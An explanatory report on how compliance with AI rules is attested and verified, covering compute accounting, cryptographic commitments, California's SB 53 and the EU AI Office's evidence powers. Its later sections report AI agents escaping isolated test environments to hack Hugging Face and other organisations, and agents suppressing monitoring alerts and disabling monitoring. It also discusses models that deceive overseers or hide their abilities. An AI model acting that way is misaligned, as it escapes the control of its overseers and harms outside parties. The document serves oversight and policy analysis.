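# Verifying compliance with AI rules: what developers can attest, what governments can check, and how states could check one another

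## What it means to attest to and verify compliance with an AI rule

AI verification means checking whether the companies and states that build AI follow the rules that apply to them. Those rules may come from a statute, a treaty or a company's own published promises. Verification borrows from financial auditing, arms control and a branch of computer science that studies how one party can prove something to another who does not trust it. Most of the activity these rules cover takes place inside private data centres, so outsiders rarely see it and have to rely on indirect evidence.

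One hypothetical rule can illustrate most of the ideas in this section: any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must pass a stated test before release. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training produces a model from data, while inference runs the finished model to get outputs. The 10^26 figure is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. If an AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10,000 such chips need about 290 days to reach the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that the first model to exceed it was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

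### From attestation to enforcement

Suppose a developer finishes a model and sends the regulator a signed letter. Training took 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the letter reads, and the model passed the test. This is an attestation: a statement by the regulated party that it has met a rule, backed by a signature, a document or a technical proof. It is cheap and it may well be true. But it comes from the party with the most to lose from a bad answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, likewise treats self-reporting as no substitute for outside checks. (Confusingly, the brief uses the word "attest" for what the outside checker does. The vocabulary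 of this field has not settled.)

Verification starts when someone other than the developer gains evidence. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a training compute figure, and "evaluation" to mean measuring what a system is like. The imaginary rule needs both an evaluation, which is running the test on the model, and verification, which is confirming that the developer ran that test on the same model it later released. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation with access to internal evidence does both and reports how confident it is.

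An audit describes a company as it was on certain dates. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore call for continuous monitoring between deeper reviews.

Arms control specialists draw the line between monitoring and verification more sharply. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, defines monitoring as gathering data and verification as a political-level judgement about whether a party is complying. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control*, found this division in the treaties between Washington and Moscow. The two sides exchanged data and hosted inspectors, but each decided for itself what the data meant. Inspectors could therefore report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". In the AI case,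 reading a data centre's power meter is monitoring, while concluding from the reading that somebody carried out a 10^26 FLOP training run is verification, and two honest experts could disagree about that conclusion.

Enforcement is what follows verification, such as a fine, a blocked release or sanctions between states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, mostly leaves enforcement to others and refers apparent breaches to the UN Security Council. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also separates verification from enforcement, but notes that some hardware could do both, such as a chip that blocks forbidden programs.

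### What rules are about, and what traces it leaves

AI rules can cover things other than computation. The feature a rule regulates, called its regulated property, largely determines what evidence a checker could find.

| Regulated property | Example of a rule | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | A threshold on training FLOP | Physical (chips, buildings, electricity) and digital (job logs) |
| Data | No prohibited biological sequences in the training data | Digital; anyone with access can copy or move the files |
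| Test results | A model must pass a stated test | Digital; a checker with access to the model can often repeat the test |
| Security | Outsiders must not be able to reach the model's files | Mixed; inspectors can examine locks and hardware more easily than staff habits |
| Internal procedure | A committee must approve each release | Documents and people's memories |
| Use | No deployment for a stated military purpose | Digital logs; public products are visible, internal use mostly is not |

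Computation leaves the best physical trace. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or people because they are physical objects and exist in limited numbers. However, this trace mainly shows scale. A satellite image can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not whether its chips are training a language model or simulating the weather. Outsiders without access have to rely on estimates. When a developer publishes no details of a model's training, for example, Epoch AI roughly estimates the computation used from the model's scores on standard tests.

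Internal procedures are hard to verify for a different reason. Minutes can show that a meeting took place, but perhaps little about whether anyone listened. The best evidence may come from staff. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes suit practices that plainly affect most employees' daily work. Intentions leave no direct evidence, and Harack and colleagues exclude agreements about beliefs or intent because they consider them unverifiable even in theory.

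### Declared and undeclared activity

Computer scientists call the party that claims compliance the prover and the party that checks the claim the verifier. The prover can be a company facing a regulator or a state facing another state, which affects how much evidence is enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for states that might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks, a level of opposition few domestic regulators will face.

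Baker and colleagues start from what the prover has declared, meaning reported to the verifier, and divide the problem in two. The verifier has to establish that declared activity is as described and follows the rule. It also has to establish that there is no undeclared activity on a scale that matters. Each half can fail in two ways, which gives a developer four ways to break the imaginary rule:

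- It reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that really took 1.4 × 10^26.
- It reports the run correctly, releases the model without the test, and hopes that nobody notices.
- It carries out an extra run, which it does not report, on chips that the verifier knows about.
- It carries out the extra run on chips that the verifier does not know about.

It is tempting to think that a very good check on the first half goes some way towards the second. It does not. Say the developer declares twelve training runs and the verifier examines all twelve without a single error. Now add a thirteenth run in a building that is missing from the list. A violator with any sense keeps the declared runs clean, so all twelve checks come out clean whether or not the thirteenth exists:

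P(twelve clean checks | hidden run) = P(twelve clean checks | no hidden run) = 1

By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses does not change the odds between them. The verifier's detailed knowledge of twelve runs therefore adds nothing to what it already knew about a thirteenth.

Compute accounting connects the two halves by subtracting the work a verifier has confirmed from the work a cluster could have done. Suppose a known cluster could perform 5 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the verifier has confirmed 4.6 × 10^26 of declared work, only 4 × 10^25 is left, too little for an undeclared run above the threshold. If it has confirmed only 3 × 10^26, there is room for one such run and nearly enough for two. Harack and colleagues see compute accounting as one of the main reasons to build AI agreements around chips. It cannot help with the fourth case on the list,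 because a verifier cannot count the capacity of a cluster it does not know exists.

The whole scheme is only as strong as its weakest check across the four cases, because a violator will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If the verifier would catch the first three kinds with 95% probability and the fourth with 20%, its chance of catching a careful violator is about 20%, and money spent on improving the first three checks is wasted. However, Baker and colleagues, whose report sets out six layers of checks to cover all the cases, point out that small violations can add up. A violator could do half a training run in the unexplained hours of a known cluster and the other half in a hidden one, so they suggest setting the limit for each check below the limit in the rule.

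Proving that something does not exist is harder than proving that it does. A state can demonstrate an AI capability it has, but showing that it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence and may never fully convince others. Ifft concludes that inspectorates may know enough to declare a party in breach but should be careful about certifying compliance, because they may not have visited the right site or interviewed the right people.

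### When compliance misses the point

Attestation and verification concern whether the developer followed the rule as written, not whether the rule achieves anything. Lawmakers who choose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for example, presumably want to catch dangerous models. They use computation as a stand-in for danger because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

Training compute can fail as a stand-in for a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. The difference came from post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long pass over its data. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, new post-training techniques let developers cut the compute for that first pass about tenfold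 for the same performance. Even with perfect verification, a compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the stronger model on those tasks.

The quantity itself is also hard to define. Epoch AI raises, but does not settle, the question of whether a large model's training counts towards a smaller model's total when a developer uses the large model to write training material for the smaller one. A rule that leaves this open gives the verifier nothing definite to check. Arms control has long had the same problem, and Podvig and Woolf trace many early compliance concerns to vague treaty language.

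Passing a test doesn't prove that a model is safe, because its developer may have known the questions. In *AI Verification*, published in *Lawfare*, Harack (2026) points out that a prover (the party demonstrating compliance) who has seen the test in detail can "teach to the test" and keep to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

The verifier also has reason to keep secrets. Some tests are themselves sensitive, since a test of what a model knows about biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge. The developer will not hand over its training methods or its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Between states, verification could also expose military secrets, and the trade-off between transparency and security has caused agreements to fail before. The verifier needs enough information to reach a judgement and very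 little else. Under the imaginary rule, that might be a result of "pass" or "fail", together with good grounds for believing that it came from the right test on the right model.

### Commitments and random checks

One of the simplest tools for this is the cryptographic commitment. The developer takes a file and runs it through a hash function, a procedure that turns data of any size into a short string of characters. With one common function the string is 64 characters long, whether the file holds a single page or an entire model. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to construct a second file with the same string. (If the file could hold only a few possible contents, such as "pass" or "fail", an outsider could try each in turn, so the developer first adds some random characters.)

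The developer gives the verifier the string now and keeps the file. If the verifier later asks for the file, it computes the string again and compares it with the original. A match means that the developer has not changed the file in the meantime. Under the imaginary rule, the developer commits to the model at the time of the test, and on release day the verifier can confirm that it is the same model. A match does not show that the file's contents are true, since a developer can just as easily commit to a false training log.

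To find false records, somebody has to look at them, and looking at all of them would be slow and would expose everything. Harack and colleagues describe the usual compromise. The prover commits to a large number of records, and the verifier then picks a small fraction for the prover to reveal. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

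1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of the records is false, each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a true record, and the probability that all n checks do is (1 − p)^n. With 1% of records false and 300 checks, that is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Sampling is attractive because the size of the pool hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work about as well for ten million records as for a hundred thousand.

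The formula assumes that the verifier chooses records at random, and only after the prover has committed to them. Otherwise, the prover could alter the records it expects to show. The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it sees. If the verifier recognises only half of them, the 95% chance of detection falls to about 78%.

Sampling also works poorly when the share of false records is very small. A single false entry among 100,000 has a 0.3% chance of turning up in 300 checks. Baker and colleagues make the general point that sampling methods may not be able to tell small violations from noise. Under the imaginary rule, a single false test result could be the entire violation, so a verifier would do better to check that entry every time and sample the rest. And p covers only the records in the pool, so a training run that the developer never recorded has no chance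 of being selected, however large n is.

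## California's frontier AI law: companies held to the safety plans they publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans. The state does not write or approve these plans, but it can seek a fine if a developer breaks its plan. The law relies on attestation backed by the threat of a lawsuit, and involves no cryptography, random sampling or outside inspectors.

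### What developers owe

The law covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in that total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by counting only the initial training run. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A young company could therefore train a very capable model with investors' money and have fairly few duties under the law.

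The law's central requirement, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does if so. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise. One developer can promise particular safeguards at a particular level of capability while another promises a careful review, and both meet the requirement. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

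Several other documents are due after that, some to the public and some to the state.

| Document | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Yearly review; new version within 30 days of a material change |
| Report on a new or substantially changed model | Public | At or before release |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
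| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |

Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years.

Large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misread its framework could have a defence against the charge of misleading the public and still be liable for breaking the framework.

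The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so watchdog groups and rival companies can complain in public but cannot bring a case under SB 53.

SB 53 does not require audits, which California addresses in two separate laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. A company's own staff are the main source of inside evidence that the company does not control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report violations, or dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, to regulators or to their employer. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees can go to court if the company retaliates, and large developers must also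 give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came within six weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

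OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report released with the model, the company wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability and that the safeguards therefore did not apply. The company also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

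So the parties disagreed about the rule, and under one reading of the rule they also disagreed about the model:

| | The model has long-range autonomy | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's reading | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI's reading | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

If the safeguards were missing, OpenAI kept its promise only in the bottom right-hand case, where it is right about both the wording and the model.

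Outsiders can argue about the wording on equal terms because the text is public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, which seems right, since the company wrote the sentence and could have rewritten it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks.

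The question of autonomy is much harder to settle from outside. OpenAI said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is awkward for OpenAI but isn't decisive, because a ranking doesn't establish how much autonomy counts as "long-range". An outsider would need the full test results and a record of how the experts reached their view, and would also want to know when OpenAI's staff first interpreted the framework as the company now does. The good-faith exception would probably protect the company's statements if staff were already using that interpretation in internal messages before the release, but it might not if the interpretation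 first appeared when somebody noticed the problem.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Missing risk levels

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a different kind of allegation, that risk levels were missing for two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. An omission is much easier to check than a claim about autonomy, because anyone can open the published report and look for the rating. The complaint also has a basis beyond the company's own promises, since SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results, in their reports on new models.

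It is less clear what a missing rating would prove. OpenAI might have made the assessment and left out the result, which would be a failure of disclosure, or it might never have made the assessment, which would be a failure of the safety process itself. The published report would look the same either way. Whether a summary of results must include a formal level is another question of wording, like the one in February.

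These documents also change, which creates a practical difficulty. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on 9 September, adding, among other things, that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI deserves credit for including a change log, but a log written by the developer is one more attestation. A critic who wants to show what a report contained on release day needs a dated copy or a cryptographic commitment to that version.

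### The Hugging Face incident

A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

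OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Any system built on attestation has this problem, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. SB 53's 15-day deadline for incident reports runs from discovery, so the worse a company's monitoring is, the later it has to report.

SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. One reason is that the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software platform causes neither. Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only where this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, so whether it applies to the hack is open to argument. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and SB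 1047, a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, called the outcome a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### From subpoena to lawsuit

California still had its general powers of investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal inquiry and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and made the subpoena public on 1 October. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence. It differs from everything in SB 53's table of reports in that the state, not the company, chooses the questions. (The EU's AI Office has a comparable power to demand information from model providers.)

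The state and OpenAI disagree about how fully the company answered the subpoena. The state alleges that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face one. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give many briefings and hand over few documents. But a briefing is an attestation, and a subpoena is meant to obtain the evidence needed to check it.

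The argument over the number of incidents shows the difficulty. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the incidents individually. The figure may also be too low, even if nobody is hiding anything. The Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that Bonta's office noted in the suit that OpenAI had itself reported in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can switch off alerts, even a complete set of company records could omit some incidents.

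The state sued on 16 November 2026. It alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models, conduct that closely resembles an SB 53 violation. Yet the caption of the complaint omits SB 53 and cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances.

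One likely reason is that the older laws offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas in this suit the state wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines sought in the suit would be small. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* put the request at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements.

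OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This objection has some merit. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, alleging similar losses of control across the industry. (Private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if the practice they are challenging lost them money or property, so the law is open to more plaintiffs than SB 53.) But a problem that other companies share can still be a breach of the law, and OpenAI's reply does not address whether its public assurances about testing were true. OpenAI also says that it has published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled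 on any of the allegations.

The most useful part of the lawsuit for verification may be discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautioned that the public may see little of it if the parties settle before trial. Litigation is also slow. The suit was filed four months after the attack, and by the time a judge examines the July 2026 test environment, OpenAI will presumably have replaced it.

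### Should companies write their own rules?

The case for SB 53's approach is mostly practical. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. That was possible partly because OpenAI and some other developers already had safety plans. A legislature would have struggled to write a rule about models that hide their abilities from testers, and any figure it chose might have been out of date within a year. Developers know more about their models than the state does, and they can revise a safety plan in weeks.

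The law also gave outsiders a basis for challenging companies. A small watchdog group with no access to OpenAI compared one of the company's promises with a product release and raised a specific objection within days. OpenAI now has to argue that it complied, whereas before 2026 it could have answered that its framework was voluntary.

But each company writes its own safety plan, so it also decides how easy the plan is to break. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a very low floor, requiring companies to choose a safety plan, be honest about it, change it when necessary and not violate it. Companies also have an incentive to lower that floor by making their plans vague. OpenAI got into difficulty in February because its framework tied specific safeguards to a specific risk level. If a developer had promised only to "apply appropriate mitigations", the Midas Project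 would have had almost nothing to check. Because each precise promise exposes a company to bad publicity and a penalty of up to $1 million, a cautious lawyer will recommend vaguer wording at the next revision.

This objection is strong, but it doesn't rule out the idea. The state could let developers keep writing their own plans but require them to name, before each release, the test and the score that would trigger each safeguard. The February dispute would then have been about a test result instead of the phrase "in conjunction with", although someone outside OpenAI would still have needed access to check the result.

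## The EU's AI Office: formal demands for evidence from model providers

California had to use its general subpoena power to question OpenAI, but the European Union wrote a similar power into its 2024 AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, test the models itself and, in serious cases, have them taken off the market.

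### Duties and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot or software agent, can perform many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This compute threshold is a thousandth of the one in SB 53.

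Article 53 of the Act applies to nearly all providers of such models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act, as adopted, presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons among these systemic risks.

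Article 55 is broad enough that two companies could honestly disagree about what it means to reduce a risk. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to add detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets the same duties.

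The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta's refusal does not exempt it from Articles 53 and 55, but it leaves the Office without an agreed list of what to ask Meta for.

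The Office has a firmer basis for insisting on outside testing with companies that have signed the Code than with those that have not, such as Meta. The Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but does not say that an outsider must carry it out, although Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has described testing by external experts as an obligation under the Act.

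### From a letter to a recall

The Office prefers to start assessing compliance through informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these are not enough, the Office can use its formal powers.

| Step | What the Office gains | What the provider can be fined for |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Documents and other information needed to show compliance | Ignoring the request, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
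| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model, for the Office or outside experts it appoints | Refusing access or obstructing the evaluation |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Changes to the provider's conduct, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Failing to carry out the measures |

A legal briefing on Mondaq explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a bad answer. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can move to an evaluation. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can then demand access to the model through an API (the interface that lets other software send questions to a model) or access to source code. API access lets testers see how the finished model responds but tells them very little about how the developer trained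 it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company that intentionally or negligently gives a false answer faces the same maximum fine as one that breaches the safety duties.

### The requests of August 2026

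The Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began, very probably on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers and saw the process from their side. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend before the Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. 29 August was the Saturday of that weekend.

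One set of questions went to providers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Office asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The other set covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed data summaries nor taken part in the informal talks. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen instead said that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions. Borak and AFP give "more than 30" as the total for both sets, which fits Virkkunen's figures better. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

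Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". The title is a little confusing because, when the Office investigates AI systems (finished products), a company may decline to answer a "simple" request and can be fined only for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes no such freedom for model providers, who can be fined for ignoring a request.

The copyright questions start with whether a company has posted a summary of its training data on its website, which anyone can check. It is much harder to tell whether the summary is complete. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found in January 2026 that leading companies' disclosures were still vague, and a vague summary can omit a dataset without including any false statements.

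### Questions about the escaped agents

The Office was looking into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and three intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models into outside organisations' systems, which happened during security tests in which the models should have had no internet access. Both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin wrote, citing Euronews.

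On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Explaining the move to journalists in Lisbon, Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Brussels asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

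The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on 6 December. The Commission had announced no findings or fines against either company.

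Any case may depend on whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption covers the companies' tests. However, Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

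The Commission's case looks stronger for a model that is already on sale, or soon will be, than for an experimental one the developer never releases. If the lawyers are right about experimental models, the Office could struggle to compel evidence about some of a company's most dangerous tests.

### Tips from staff and customers

The Office also collects evidence that providers have not chosen to send, through a whistleblower tool open to engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others who work with a provider. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they can submit a report in any EU language through a secure inbox, follow its progress and answer further questions without giving their names. Follow-up questions are useful because a first tip is rarely complete. An official who reads that "the March test was faked" will want to know which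 test, who ran it and where the records are.

Article 89(2) creates a second channel by giving downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, a right to complain to the Office about the model's provider. These companies are well placed to notice missing documentation or a model that does not behave as described, but they see no more of its training than other customers do. Some may also hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

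Any person or organisation can use the general complaints tool, but it is not anonymous and does not cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. A watchdog like the Midas Project therefore could not use it to challenge a provider's safety testing, but could still write to the Office or go to the press.

### Declarations of conformity

The Act has different rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These rules follow a method the EU has long used for toys and machinery. Before selling the product, the maker checks it against the legal requirements, compiles a technical file and signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years. The declaration is an attestation, and for most of the listed uses nobody else has to check it before the sale. An accredited outside body, called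 a notified body, must assess certain biometric systems if the maker has not fully applied official technical standards. AI built into a product such as a medical device goes through whatever outside check the law already requires for that product.

This works best when a product has a fixed purpose and a standard describes what a good one looks like. A tool for ranking job applications can come close to meeting both conditions. A general-purpose model has no single use to certify, and its developer may change it several times a year, so the Act requires no declaration of conformity for the model itself. Instead, its provider has continuing duties, and the Office can ask for evidence at any time.

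The EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The delay did not affect the Office's powers over model providers.

### Could the Office recognise a false answer?

Suppose a provider tells the Office that its agents have escaped from test environments twice since August, when the real number is nine. The letter itself might look fine, so the Office would have to find a contradiction elsewhere, perhaps in an earlier incident report, a complaint from a company that the agents broke into, or a message from an employee. Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon suggest that the Office has learned of some incidents so far in roughly this way, with journalists supplying the missing information.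 The Office might never discover an escape this way if it harmed no one outside the company.

The Office has a better chance of checking claims about a finished model. If a provider reports that its model completes 5% of a set of hacking tasks and the Office's testers measure 40%, the provider needs to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, since results depend on the tools and time that testers give a model. The testers also need to know that they have the same model the provider sells, which a cryptographic commitment could help establish.

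Claims about the past are harder to check. Evaluating the finished model will not show how much computation went into training it or how well the developer isolated a test last July. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check them, including claims about compute and test results. They are right about the gap. The Office can demand the underlying logs, but the provider keeps those too, and may falsify them if it is prepared to falsify a summary.

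Interviews could help, because several people would struggle to keep a false story consistent. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Mondaq mentions inspections of a company's premises only for AI systems under the Office's supervision, so it is less clear that officials could visit a developer's offices to check a claim about a model.

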